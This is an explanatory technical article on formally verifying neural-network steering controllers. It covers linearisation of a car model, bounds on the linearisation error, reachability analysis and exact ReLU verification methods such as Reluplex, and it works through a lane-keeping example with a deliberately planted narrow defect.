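# Formal verification of learned controllers on linearised models, compared with simulation and road testing

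## Learned controllers, linear models and three kinds of evidence

Formal verification of a learned controller is a mathematical check that a machine controlled by a neural network cannot reach a dangerous state from any starting state in a declared set. A learned controller, also called a policy, is a trained neural network that maps a measured state or a camera image to a command, such as a steering angle. The check works on equations that describe the machine, which engineers often simplify to linear ones first because those are much easier to search exhaustively. Developers also test the same controllers in simulators and on roads. All three methods provide evidence about whether a controller that has behaved well so far still contains a rare, unseen failure.

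Training a controller is attractive when a designer can score good behaviour but cannot write a rule that produces it. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts the network to raise a numerical reward. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, point out that raising the reward gives no formal guarantee about the resulting controller. The other common method is imitation. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, trained networks to steer a simulated car from camera images by copying a conventional path-following controller. They then let a network drive, used the conventional controller to compute the right correction whenever the car wandered, and retrained on the corrections. With either method, training shapes the network's output on the states that came up during training, but its output between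 those states is a by-product that nobody specified.

### How a network computes a command

A feedforward network works in layers. In the notation of Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, layer i takes the output of the layer before it and computes

zᵢ = σ(Wᵢ zᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

where Wᵢ is a matrix of weights, bᵢ is a vector of constants, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Training sets the weights and constants. Most verification work concerns networks in which σ is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero.

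Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the toy example f(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) + 3. The output stays at 3 until x = 0.5 and then rises with slope 2, so the single unit puts one bend in a straight line. A network with many units consists of linear pieces joined at such bends, and on any single piece it is an ordinary linear formula. Tran and Xiang (2020), in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, note that an exact computation may have to track a number of regions that grows exponentially with the number of units. The steering networks that Ghalan and colleagues verified range from 5,152 to 101,888 units.

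### A car and its closed loop

The controller in this example was invented for illustration, and nobody has trained it or driven with it. The vehicle data come from Ghalan and colleagues. The car travels at a constant v = 8.94 m/s (20 mph), has a wheelbase of L = 3.005 m, and receives a new steering command every 0.2 s. The lane is 3.5 m wide and the car is 2.164 m wide with its mirrors, so a centred car has 0.668 m of room on each side.

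Two numbers describe where the car is. The lateral offset y is the distance of the car's centre from the lane's centre (some papers call it cross-track error), and the heading error ψ is the angle between the car and the lane. With steering angle δ, the equations of motion are

dy/dt = v sin ψ

dψ/dt = (v/L) tan δ

This is the kinematic bicycle model. It treats each axle as a single wheel and leaves out tyre slip, the car's mass and any delay in the steering. Published studies use closely related models. Tuncali and colleagues verified a neural path-following controller in *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (2018). Their car moved at constant speed and had the same equation for sideways motion, but the network commanded the turn rate directly. In *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022), four lane-keeping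 networks steered a car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and the car's state included an offset and a heading error.

Apart from one defect, the example's controller is

δ = −0.15y − 0.8ψ

with angles in radians and y in metres. A car that is 0.3 m off centre and parallel to the lane gets a command of −0.045 rad, about 2.6 degrees back towards the middle.

Engineers call the machine under control the plant, and the plant and controller together the closed loop. The controller's command changes the plant's state, which becomes the controller's next input. Li and colleagues write this as x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))), where x is the state, π the controller and f the plant over one time step. The loop can correct small errors. Suppose a centred car, pointing straight ahead, receives a stray command of 0.05 rad for one step. Each later command opposes the drift, so the offset peaks at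 about 8 cm roughly 0.6 s after the stray command began, then shrinks.

Feedback can also worsen the error from a bad command, if the car reaches a state where the network steers the wrong way again, or correct it too late. Kresse and colleagues describe a car approaching an obstacle too fast to brake in time. The car is safe for now because it hasn't hit anything, but no available command will keep it safe. The mistake was made some steps earlier, so checking each command by its immediate effect would miss it.

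### Safety properties and the limits of a verifier

A safety property states what must never happen. In the example, the offset must never exceed 0.668 m in either direction. This property concerns the plant's state, whereas a check on the network alone can only concern its outputs, for instance that the steering command stays below 0.2 rad over some range of offsets. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) distinguishes these tasks as closed-loop and open-loop verification, respectively. Their results can differ. A controller may exceed an output limit and still keep the car in its lane because feedback corrects the error, and a modest limit on each command does not by itself rule out a slow drift over the line.

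The reachable set contains every state the closed loop can be in at a given time, starting from a given set of states. The closed loop is safe if the reachable set never includes an unsafe state. This set often can't be computed exactly. Kresse and colleagues note that the problem is undecidable for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case. Verifiers usually compute a larger set that is certain to contain the true one. If the larger set contains no unsafe states, the closed loop is safe. An overlap with the unsafe states is inconclusive, because the car may never be able to reach the states in the overlap.

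A counterexample is a specific starting state or input for which the model violates the property. It is spurious if it exists only because of the approximation. A verifier is sound if it never reports that a model is safe when it can fail. Liu and colleagues call a verifier complete if it never returns "unknown" and every violation it reports is real. A sound verifier can be incomplete, and many fast ones are. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines soundness slightly differently, requiring counterexamples to be genuine as well. Under either definition, soundness applies only to the model the verifier receives, so if the model's equations are wrong, a correct proof about the model may not hold for the car.

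A ReLU network is piecewise linear. If the plant is linear as well, and advances in discrete time steps, then the whole closed loop is also piecewise linear, with a finite number of pieces, over any fixed number of steps. Tran and Xiang report that one family of methods can analyse this combination without approximation. The car's equations are not linear, because they contain a sine and a tangent. Engineers therefore linearise them by replacing sin ψ with ψ and tan δ with δ. This is accurate for small angles, but they have to bound the remaining error before the result applies to the original equations.

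### What a proof, a simulation and a road test each support

A proof can show that the model of the car stays in its lane for a stated time from every starting state in a declared set. Testing cannot show this, because even a short interval of offsets contains infinitely many values. But the proof covers only the declared set and the model. It does not cover a gust of wind if the equations have no wind in them, or a car that starts 10 cm outside the set. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, verified neural steering controllers for a small racing car and then ran experiments with the real vehicle. They found that verification correlated strongly with safe behaviour in cases that resembled the modelled environment, which is encouraging but leaves open how close the resemblance must be.

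A simulation uses a more detailed model than the linear one but supports a narrower claim, that the car stayed in its lane in particular runs of a particular simulator. CARLA can render fog, night and low sun, none of which appears in the bicycle equations, and the simulated car can run the same network as a real one, including its camera input. The tester does not need to look inside the controller. The tasks that Corso, Moss and colleagues list in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* include falsification, which is a guided search for a failing run, and finding the most likely failure. A single failing run shows that the controller can fail in the simulator. A batch of clean runs does not rule out failure, but it can support a bound on how often failures occur if the starting conditions are drawn by a stated rule.

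Road testing does not rely on a model. The tyres, the light and the other drivers are real, so there is no need to argue that a failure would also happen outside a computer. A clean record shows only that this vehicle, with this software, stayed in its lane over these miles. Any claim about the next million miles requires a statistical argument and the assumption that they will resemble the miles already driven. Corso and colleagues also note that real-world testing can be too dangerous while a system is still in development.

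The most useful kind of evidence depends on the type of failure. A proof attempt will expose a failure confined to a tiny region of states that the equations represent well, while simulation and road testing will probably miss it. Verification on those equations will not reveal a failure caused by something they omit, such as a worn tyre.

### A defect four millimetres wide

The example's controller contains a failure of the small-region sort. Its full formula is δ = −0.15y − 0.8ψ + s(y), where

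s(y) = 250 [ReLU(y − 0.298) − 2 ReLU(y − 0.300) + ReLU(y − 0.302)]

All three units give zero below y = 0.298 m. Above that, the first unit makes their combined output rise at 250 rad per metre, to 0.5 rad at 0.300 m. The second unit then makes it fall at the same rate, to zero at 0.302 m, and the third keeps it at zero beyond that point. This forms a triangular spike 0.5 rad high and 4 mm wide at its base. A ReLU network can also represent the linear part, since any number u equals ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u), so the whole controller is a network with five units in one hidden layer.

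A car at exactly y = 0.300 m, parallel to the lane, should receive a command of −0.045 rad but receives +0.455 rad. According to the equations of motion, 0.2 s later the car is 0.56 m off centre and points outward by 0.29 rad (about 17 degrees), though it is still in its lane. The next command, −0.32 rad, correctly turns the car back hard, but it comes too late, and after another 0.2 s the offset is 0.90 m. An engineer looking at the moment the car crossed the line would therefore see the controller steering correctly.

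Ordinary measures of quality would not reveal the defect either. The spike covers 4 mm of the 1,336 mm range of offsets that keep the car in its lane, or 0.3%. Averaged over that range, it changes the command by 0.00075 rad, about four hundredths of a degree, which a developer would take for rounding. Driving through the affected offsets does not reliably trigger the spike, because the controller reads the offset only every 0.2 s. A car drifting outward with a heading error of 0.05 rad moves about 9 cm sideways between readings, so it will usually cross the spike without the controller taking a reading there.

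Reading the weights might help find the spike in a network of five units, where a factor of 250 stands out. In a deep network, four successive weights of about 4 can produce the same slope without standing out among thousands of others. A search that follows the slope of the output has nothing to guide it to the spike, because one millimetre outside it the command and its slope are exactly what they would be if the spike were absent.

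Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a spike this clean, but the spike is a useful test case because its position and size are known exactly. Researchers have planted hidden failures in trained networks for much the same reason. The networks in *SoundnessBench* (2024) contain counterexamples that strong automated attacks fail to find, with at least seven in each of 22 of the 26 models, so a verifier that declares such a network safe is wrong. Those counterexamples tend to lie very close to the network's decision boundary, where violations are slight. The spike in the steering controller is a large violation, half a radian at its peak, and is hard to find only because it is so narrow.

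## Linearising the dynamics and bounding the error

To linearise a plant, an engineer picks an operating point and replaces each nonlinear function in the equations of motion with its tangent at that point. Let z collect the state and the command, so that z = (y, ψ, δ) for the car, and let f(z) be the rate at which one of the state variables changes. For an operating point z*, Taylor's theorem gives

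f(z) = f(z*) + A(z − z*) + ½ (z − z*)ᵀ H(ξ) (z − z*)

Here A contains the first derivatives of f at z*, H contains the second derivatives, and ξ is some point on the straight line between z* and z. The first two terms are the linearised model, and the third is the Lagrange remainder. The equation is exact. The position of ξ is unknown, but the largest second derivatives over a region bound the remainder everywhere in that region.

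The natural operating point for the car is the middle of the lane with the car and its wheels pointing straight ahead. The sine and the tangent both have slope 1 at zero, so the equations of motion become dy/dt = vψ and dψ/dt = (v/L)δ. While the controller holds its steering angle, the heading changes at a constant rate, ψ(t) = ψ + (v/L)δt, and integrating the lateral speed gives y(t) = y + vtψ + (v²/2L)t²δ. At t = 0.2 s, with a prime marking the value at the next reading,

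y′ = y + 1.788ψ + 0.532δ

ψ′ = ψ + 0.595δ

The term 0.532δ is the sideways movement from the car turning during the step. These two formulas solve the linear equations exactly, so they differ from the nonlinear model only because straight lines replace the sine and the tangent.

| Angle (rad) | Error in lateral speed (m/s) | Lagrange bound (m/s) | Error in turn rate (rad/s) | Lagrange bound (rad/s) |
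|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0015 | 0.0045 | 0.0010 | 0.0030 |
| 0.3 | 0.040 | 0.119 | 0.028 | 0.091 |
| 0.5 | 0.184 | 0.536 | 0.138 | 0.528 |

The angle is the heading error in the lateral-speed columns and the steering angle in the turn-rate columns. The linear model overstates how fast the car drifts sideways and understates how fast it turns. At 0.3 rad (17 degrees) the two errors are 1.5% and 3% of the true rates, and at 0.5 rad they are 4% and 8%. Tripling the angle from 0.1 to 0.3 rad multiplies the errors by about 27, because both curves have zero curvature at zero and the error therefore grows roughly as the cube of the angle. The Lagrange bound is three to four times too large here because it applies the greatest curvature in the region over the full distance from the operating point.

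### Dropping the remainder

The simplest choice is to use the linear equations and ignore the linearisation error, as control engineers routinely do. *Robust Offset-Free Lane-Keeping Control Framework for Vision-Only Automated Vehicles* (2026) builds a lane-keeping controller on a linearised bicycle model whose state contains the offset, the heading and their rates of change. This is reasonable for designing a controller, since feedback will correct modest modelling errors, but it is not a sound basis for a proof.

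The size of the linearisation error depends on the angles. Ghalan and colleagues used the linear equations to convert the 0.668 m of room in the lane into a limit on steering error. A constant error Δδ that lasts for T seconds moves the car sideways by v²T²Δδ/(2L). They set T to 1.85 s, a value they fitted to laps on which cars began to leave the lane, and obtained a limit of 0.0147 rad, or 0.84 degrees. They did not bound the linearisation error, but it is small on a straight road. A steering error of 0.0147 rad turns the car by only 0.08 rad in 1.85 s, and the neglected terms change the final offset by less than half a millimetre. The effect is larger on bends. One of their roads has corners with a radius of about 22 m, where the car must already hold a steering angle of 0.136 rad. The tangent is 1.9% steeper at that angle, so the same steering error uses up about 1 cm more of the lane.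 The approximation was good in this case, but their method had no check that would have detected a bad one.

Changing one constant in the example's controller shows how a dropped remainder can produce a false proof. If the factor 250 in the spike is replaced with 162.5, the spike is 0.325 rad high, and a car at y = 0.300 m and parallel to the lane receives a command of +0.28 rad. Under the linear equations, the car's offset peaks at 0.665 m, just inside the limit of 0.668 m, but under the nonlinear equations it peaks at 0.672 m and the car crosses the line. No angle in this manoeuvre exceeds 0.28 rad, and the two models differ by only 7 mm at the peak. An exhaustive search of the linear model from this starting state would still report that the car is safe.

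The same objection applies to any model that only approximates the plant. Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021) point out in *OVERT* that several earlier verification studies replaced the plant with a model fitted to data. A proof about such a model does not prove the same property of the original equations, because the fitted model may leave out some of the plant's behaviour.

### Adding the remainder as a disturbance

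Conservative linearisation keeps the linear equations and adds an uncertain input that is large enough to cover the remainder. *Reachability Analysis of Large Linear Systems with Uncertain Inputs* (2017) defines the term in this way, as compensating for linearisation errors by adding uncertainty. For the car, with heading errors and commands of up to 0.3 rad, the equations become

dy/dt = vψ + p, with |p| ≤ 0.119 m/s

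dψ/dt = (v/L)δ + q, with |q| ≤ 0.091 rad/s

where p and q may vary in any way within their limits. Every path of the nonlinear car is also a path of this linear car for some choice of p and q. A proof for the linear car therefore covers the nonlinear one, although the extra paths that p and q allow may produce spurious counterexamples.

The method that later work builds on comes from Althoff, Stursberg and Buss, in *Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Conservative Linearization*. They bound the remainder of each equation by

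½ γᵀ max|H| γ

where γ lists the largest distance from the operating point in each variable, and max|H| takes the largest absolute value of each second derivative over the region. A computer can find those maxima by interval arithmetic, which does sums on ranges of numbers instead of single numbers. The bounds in the table above come from this formula. An earlier method computed one overall error and applied it to every equation. Althoff and colleagues give each equation its own interval, which helps when a plant is very sensitive to errors in one variable and those errors happen to be small. They also prove that the centre of the region is the operating point that makes their bound smallest. The centre of the states visited during a step is not known before the step has been computed, so they estimate it by moving the centre of the starting set forward by half a step.

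Because the model is linear, its responses to the starting state and to the disturbance add together. A verifier can therefore compute the reachable set leaving out the linearisation error, separately compute the set of deviations that p and q could cause, and add every member of one set to every member of the other. This operation is called a Minkowski sum. For the car, the deviations over one step are at most 4.0 cm in offset and 0.018 rad in heading. *Nonlinear Reachable Set Computation and Model Predictive Control for Safe Hypersonic Re-entry* (2024) uses this sum, with the software toolbox CORA, for a vehicle entering the atmosphere.

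Controller designers use the same bound before the vehicle drives. In model predictive control, a computer repeatedly plans a short sequence of commands subject to limits on the state. *Robust Model Predictive Control for nonlinear discrete-time systems* (2024) applies the interval bound of Althoff and colleagues in this kind of control. *Robust Optimal Control for Nonlinear Systems with Parametric Uncertainties* (2023) uses a coarser version, which multiplies the square of the largest deviation from the planned path by a constant for the worst curvature. The constants can be computed once for the whole permitted region, and the bound then needs only one multiplication per equation.

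### Guessing a region and checking it

The size of the remainder depends on which states the car visits during the step, and those states depend on the remainder. Verifiers handle this circularity by choosing a trial region, bounding the remainder over all of it, and checking whether the resulting states stay inside.

Suppose the car starts a step with a heading error of up to 0.1 rad and a command of up to 0.3 rad in either direction. We first guess that the heading error stays below 0.25 rad, but the linear equations alone can take it to 0.1 + 0.595 × 0.3 = 0.279 rad, so we raise the guess to 0.30 rad. The turn-rate error of at most 0.091 rad/s adds at most 0.018 rad over the step, which brings the heading error to at most 0.297 rad. This is within the new guess, so the lateral-speed bound of 0.119 m/s, which assumed a heading error of no more than 0.30 rad, holds for the whole step.

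This argument is valid, although it can look like assuming the conclusion. The car starts inside the guessed region and moves continuously, so if it ever left, there would be a first moment at which it reached the boundary. The bound on the remainder applies up to that moment and implies that the car is still strictly inside the boundary. This is a contradiction, so the car never leaves the region. *Computing finite abstractions with robustness margins via local reachable set over-approximation* (2015) states explicitly that the bound on the approximation error is valid as long as the trajectory stays within the area chosen for the linearisation.

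The car's equations are simple enough that an engineer could skip the guess. The turn-rate error depends only on the command, so the engineer can compute the range of headings first and the lateral-speed error afterwards. Most plants don't allow the calculation to be ordered this way. For example, Althoff and colleagues test the Van der Pol oscillator, dx₁/dt = x₂ and dx₂/dt = (1 − x₁²)x₂ − x₁, in which the remainder depends on both variables and affects both of them.

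If a check fails, the verifier can enlarge the guess, as above, but a larger region has a larger remainder and the process may never converge. The verifier can instead start from a smaller set. Althoff and colleagues set a limit on the error at every step and split the set of states in two whenever the error exceeds it. Their bound contains the square of the distance from the operating point, so halving the region cuts the remainder to about a quarter. For heading errors between −0.3 and 0.3 rad, a single region gives a lateral-speed error of up to 0.119 m/s. Two regions, each with a tangent at its own centre, give up to 0.030 m/s, and four give up to 0.0074 m/s.

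The extra accuracy takes more computing time, because the verifier must follow each piece separately from then on. A fixed grid with w divisions per variable has wⁿ cells for n variables, so ten divisions for each of six variables give a million cells. Althoff and colleagues split a piece only when the error is too large, choose the direction of the cut that reduces the error most, and discard pieces that earlier ones cover. On a chain of water tanks, whose outflow depends on the square root of the water level, their method took 18 seconds with 6 tanks and 704 seconds with 30, on a desktop computer of the time. They warn that it can get stuck on highly nonlinear systems, such as chaotic ones.

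Rungger and Zamani (2018), in *Accurate reachability analysis of uncertain nonlinear systems*, present an algorithm of this kind and prove that, if it finishes, its result contains every reachable state. It may not finish, for instance if some trajectory goes to infinity within the time considered. But if the reachable states stay within a bounded region, there are settings for which it finishes and its result is as close to the true reachable set as the user likes.

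They also show that splitting is sound for starting states but not for inputs that change over time. In their example, one variable moves steadily from −1 to 1 over two seconds. The other changes at a rate equal to the first multiplied by an input w, which can take any value between −1 and 1. The second variable can end anywhere between −1 and 1, but if the input range is split into [−1, 0] and [0, 1] and each half is treated separately, it appears to end between −½ and ½ in both cases. The extreme values require an input that switches between 1 and −1 halfway through, which belongs to neither half. Althoff and colleagues had suggested that input sets could be split in the same way as sets of states. This works for the car's steering command within a single step, since the command is constant for 0.2 s, but it would be unsound for a crosswind, which can change during the step.

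A second example from Rungger and Zamani shows where conservative linearisation itself gives loose bounds. The state changes at a rate of 1/(1 + w²), again with w between −1 and 1, so a state that starts at 0 must lie between ½ and 1 after one second. The function is flat at w = 0, so linearising there removes the input and leaves a remainder of up to 1, which gives a range from 0 to 2. Splitting the states doesn't help, because the error comes entirely from the input. They therefore linearise only with respect to the state and enclose the effect of the input directly.

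### Piecewise-linear bounds

Because a single tangent fits a curve poorly over a wide range, Sidrane and colleagues enclose each nonlinear function between two chains of straight segments, one above and one below. Their algorithm, OVERT, first breaks the equations of motion into functions of one variable each. It can leave sums as they are, but it must rewrite a product of two variables as exp(log x + log y), after shifting the variables to make both positive. This step would be necessary for the car if its speed could vary, since v sin ψ would then be a product of two varying quantities.

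Where the curve bends downwards, as sin ψ does between 0 and 0.3 rad, a straight line joining two points on it gives a lower bound and a tangent gives an upper bound. Where it bends upwards, the roles are reversed. With one segment on each side, the band around the sine is at most 0.0022 wide, which corresponds to 0.020 m/s of lateral speed. The Lagrange bound on the same interval, with its tangent at the centre, allows ±0.030 m/s, a band three times as wide. To minimise the area between bound and curve, OVERT chooses where the segments meet. It then moves both bounds outwards by a small margin, 0.01 in a worked example with a pendulum, so that rounding errors cannot invalidate them.

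A piecewise-linear function has the same form as a ReLU network, so a network verifier can search the plant and the controller together. More segments tighten the bounds but slow the search, because each breakpoint adds a case to check. For a car that stays within 0.1 rad, more segments would help very little, since even the crude Lagrange bound is below 5 mm/s.

Jafarpour, Coogan and Harapanahalli (2023), in *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, bound the reachable states without linearising the plant. They construct a second system with two variables for each state variable, one for its lower limit and one for its upper limit. Simulating that system once gives a box at each moment that contains every reachable state. The sine causes no difficulty, because between −0.3 and 0.3 rad it ranges from −0.296 to 0.296. Boxes lose accuracy because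 they treat offset and heading as unrelated. A box contains a car that is far to the left and pointing further left, even if every car that far left is already turning back. Jafarpour and colleagues recover some of the lost accuracy by dividing the starting set into smaller boxes.

### Lifting to a larger linear system

Adding variables can sometimes turn a nonlinear system into a linear one. Let s = sin ψ and c = cos ψ. While the controller holds the steering angle, the heading changes at a constant rate ω = (v/L) tan δ, and

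dy/dt = vs, ds/dt = ωc, dc/dt = −ωs

For a fixed ω these equations are linear and exact. But once the controller is included, a set of starting states leads to a range of commands and so to a range of ω, which makes ωc a nonlinear product of two unknowns. The controller also reads ψ rather than s, so at every reading the verifier has to relate the two by s = sin ψ, the nonlinear function these equations were meant to avoid.

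Carleman linearisation, which dates from 1932, does this systematically for polynomial equations by adding powers of the state as new variables. For dx/dt = −x + x², the new variable x² changes at the rate −2x² + 2x³, so x³ must also become a variable, and so on without end. Stopping at the N-th power means dropping the term N·xᴺ⁺¹ from the last equation. If |x| stays below 0.3, the dropped term is at most 0.054 for N = 2 and 0.0097 for N = 4. Treating it as a bounded disturbance makes the method sound, but the bound holds only while |x| stays below 0.3, so here too the verifier must guess a region and check that the state stays inside it. The number of variables also grows quickly. Two state variables and their products up to third order make 9 variables, and ten state variables make 285. Error estimates exist for particular classes of equations, but a truncated system can still fail to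 reproduce behaviour such as the closed loop that the Van der Pol oscillator settles into.

The general idea behind such lifting is the Koopman operator, which describes how functions of the state change over time. It is linear even when the plant is not, but it usually acts on infinitely many functions. Practical versions keep a finite set of functions and often fit the linear equations to recorded trajectories. A good fit does not bound the error at states between the recorded ones, so a proof on a fitted Koopman model is open to the objection that Sidrane and colleagues raise against data-driven models in general. For two smooth functions and small angles, as in the lane-keeping example, lifting has little advantage over a tangent and a remainder.

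### How errors add up over many steps

The bounds so far cover one step. Let ε be the largest error that one step can add, and suppose that the closed loop multiplies the distance between any two states by at most λ per step. If the linear and nonlinear models start from the same state, they are at most ε apart after one step and λε + ε apart after two. After N steps the distance is at most

ε(1 + λ + … + λᴺ⁻¹) = ε(λᴺ − 1)/(λ − 1)

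or simply Nε if λ is exactly 1. Putting the example's controller, without its spike, into the step equations gives

y′ = 0.920y + 1.362ψ

ψ′ = −0.089y + 0.524ψ

The value of λ depends on how one measures distance. Two cars that differ by 0.1 rad in heading and not at all in offset will be 0.136 m apart one step later, so a measure that just takes the larger of the two numbers gives a λ above 1. A better measure for this loop is

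D = √((y + 2.22ψ)² + (3.22ψ)²)

which shrinks by a factor of 0.777 at every step. With λ = 0.777 the total error never exceeds ε/(1 − 0.777), or about 4.5ε, however long the car drives. While headings and commands stay within 0.1 rad, the Lagrange bounds give ε = 0.0034 in this measure, and the linear model's offset is never wrong by more than 1.8 cm. If they can reach 0.3 rad, ε rises to 0.099 and the same calculation allows an error of 54 cm, which would use up most of the 66.8 cm on each side of the car. Linearising once around straight-ahead driving is therefore adequate for gentle corrections, while hard ones call for splitting or for tighter bounds.

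A controller that ignores the heading, δ = −0.15y, steers the car back towards the centre but does not straighten it up in time, so the car weaves with ever larger swings. In the measure that suits this loop, λ is 1.039, so the accumulated error can reach 41ε after 5 seconds, 149ε after 10 seconds and about 1,160ε after 20. Even a very small remainder eventually makes the linear model's predictions useless.

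The spike stretches differences in offset sharply, but only over a narrow range of offsets. On its rising side, two cars whose offsets differ by 1 mm receive commands 0.25 rad apart, and one step later they are 13 cm apart. Using that factor of about 134 for the whole range of offsets would give an error bound of about 18,000ε after three steps. To get a useful bound, an analyst has to track where the car can be and apply the large factor only when it can be in the spike.

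Rungger and Zamani use the continuous-time version of the formula in their convergence proof. If two trajectories start a distance d apart and their equations differ by at most ε, they are at most eᵏᵗd + (ε/k)(eᵏᵗ − 1) apart after t seconds. The constant k limits how fast trajectories can separate, and it is always positive, so the bound grows even for a loop that pulls trajectories together. For the car, measured in plain metres and radians, the lateral-speed equation makes k at least 8.94 per second, so the bound on a small initial difference grows more than 7,000-fold in one second. This is enough to prove that an algorithm converges but far too loose to show that a car stays in its lane. The relation between the error in one step and the error over a whole run also depends on the length of the step. Wetzlinger, Kulmburg and colleagues study this dependence in *Adaptive Reachability Algorithms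 for Nonlinear Systems Using Abstraction Error Analysis* in order to tune verifiers automatically.

### Motion between readings

The step equations give the car's position only when the controller takes a reading. Under the nonlinear equations, the car with the shortened spike leaves the lane between readings. Its offset is 0.453 m, 0.648 m and 0.660 m at the first three readings after the bad command, all inside the lane, but it peaks at 0.672 m between the last two, about 0.12 s after the reading of 0.648 m. Even a verifier that checked the exact nonlinear equations at every reading would miss this crossing.

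The car's sideways acceleration limits how far it can move off a straight line between readings. Over an interval of length h, a curve whose second derivative never exceeds M deviates from the straight line between its endpoints by at most Mh²/8. The sideways acceleration is at most (v²/L) tan|δ|, so with h = 0.2 s the deviation is at most 0.133 tan|δ| metres. In the step that contains the peak, the command δ is −0.135 rad, so the deviation is at most 1.8 cm. Adding this to the higher of the two readings gives 0.678 m, so the verifier would no longer declare the car safe. Althoff and colleagues apply the same idea to sets. They compute the reachable set at the start and end of a step, take the smallest convex shape that contains both, and enlarge it until it covers every path between them.

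A related error arises if the engineer only approximates the equations when converting them to discrete steps. Sidrane and colleagues use Euler's method for their pendulum, which assumes that every rate of change keeps its initial value throughout the step. OVERT's guarantee therefore applies to the discrete equations and does not cover their difference from continuous motion. Their method allows a short step, which keeps that difference small, but the car's step of 0.2 s is long. Euler's method would give y′ = y + 1.788ψ for the car, omitting the term 0.532δ. With the original spike, the calculated offset one step after the bad command would be 0.300 m, while the nonlinear equations give 0.56 m, an error of 26 cm from the time step alone. The linear solution used here avoids most of this error. A plant that is exactly linear between commands, as some aircraft models are, has no remainder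 to bound. Both still need the allowance for motion between readings.

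## Searching a controller's whole input set for a bad command

A ReLU network is already piecewise linear, so it needs no linearising, but the number of pieces makes it hard to check. To check a controller alone, without the plant, an engineer asks whether any single input in a declared set produces a command outside declared limits. For the lane-keeping car, the set could be every offset y between −0.4 and 0.4 m with zero heading error, and the steering command could be required to stay below 0.2 rad in either direction. Without the spike, the command would never exceed 0.06 rad over this range.

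Verifiers take the question as a description of failure: y is in the range and either δ ≥ 0.2 or δ ≤ −0.2. SAT (satisfiable) means that some input fits the description, and the verifier returns that input as a counterexample. UNSAT means that no input fits, so the limit holds. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) writes the same question as an optimisation problem, where the verifier looks for the worst output over the input set and compares it with the limit.

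Searching for a bad command is informative only if the inputs can vary. In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues queried a network that parks a simulated car using 61 lidar distances and some vehicle signals. One query asked whether the network could combine near-full throttle with a hard left turn while cars stood on both sides of the parking space. All six queries came back UNSAT, meaning that no allowed input satisfied them. But the researchers appear to have fixed the inputs at values recorded in three situations, so running the network once on each recording would have given the same answers. When they added random noise to the lidar readings, the forbidden left turn appeared in 11% of cases at one noise level. They leave queries over ranges of inputs to future work.

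### Exact search by cases

A ReLU unit is on when its input is positive and off otherwise. Fixing the state of every unit selects one of the network's linear pieces, and the conditions for those states are linear inequalities. Linear programming, a standard method for optimising a linear formula subject to linear inequalities, can then find the largest and smallest command on that piece.

The spike's three units, A, B and C, switch on in that order as y increases. The cases are few enough to work out by hand.

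| Units on | Offsets (m) | Command δ (rad) | Range of δ (rad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −0.4 to 0.298 | −0.15y | −0.045 to 0.060 |
| A | 0.298 to 0.300 | −0.15y + 250(y − 0.298) | −0.045 to 0.455 |
| A, B | 0.300 to 0.302 | −0.15y + 250(0.302 − y) | −0.045 to 0.455 |
| A, B, C | 0.302 to 0.4 | −0.15y | −0.060 to −0.045 |

The controller exceeds the limit, and the worst input is y = 0.300 m, which produces a command of 0.455 rad. If the limit were 0.5 rad, the same table would prove that the controller stays within it.

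The network has five units, including the two that carry the linear part. These units have 32 possible combinations of states, but only five occur. With a single input and one hidden layer, n units can divide the input range into at most n + 1 pieces. That limit does not apply to networks with many inputs. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) note in *Reluplex* that a solver that lists the cases may face 2ⁿ subproblems for n units, and that this worst case also occurs in practice.

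A mixed-integer encoding leaves the choice of cases to a general-purpose optimiser. If the input z of a unit lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then its output r satisfies

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ ua, r ≤ z − l(1 − a), with a = 0 or 1

Setting a = 1 forces r = z, and a = 0 forces r = 0. For unit A, l is −0.698 and u is 0.102. The optimiser first lets a take fractional values, which makes the problem a linear programme, and then fixes the variables at 0 or 1, one at a time, where necessary. This method is exact, but Everett warns that it is often too slow for reasonably sized networks.

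Reluplex postpones splitting units into cases. It gives each unit separate input and output variables, which may be inconsistent during the search. For the query δ ≥ 0.2, a run might begin with y = 0 and an output of 0.001 for unit A, which makes the command 0.25 rad. Every linear equation holds, but A's input is −0.298, so its output should be zero. Setting the output to zero would bring the command below 0.2 rad, so the solver can instead raise A's input to 0.001 by moving y to 0.299 m. The command is then 0.205 rad, B and C are correctly off, and the solver has found a counterexample without splitting any unit. It splits a unit only when such repairs keep failing.

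Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU units, while earlier dedicated tools had handled only a single layer of 10 to 20 units. Among other properties, they proved that the networks always report no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away. Marabou, the tool that Bellotti and colleagues used, combines linear programming with case splits, much as Reluplex does.

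### Why no method is always fast

Katz and colleagues state that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. The hardness follows from translating 3-SAT into a verification problem. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy every clause in a list, with clauses such as "a or not b or d". The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. For the example clause, it has the unit ReLU(b − a − d), which is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. To rule out fractional inputs, it also computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable x, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. The list has a solution exactly when some input makes all these quantities zero.

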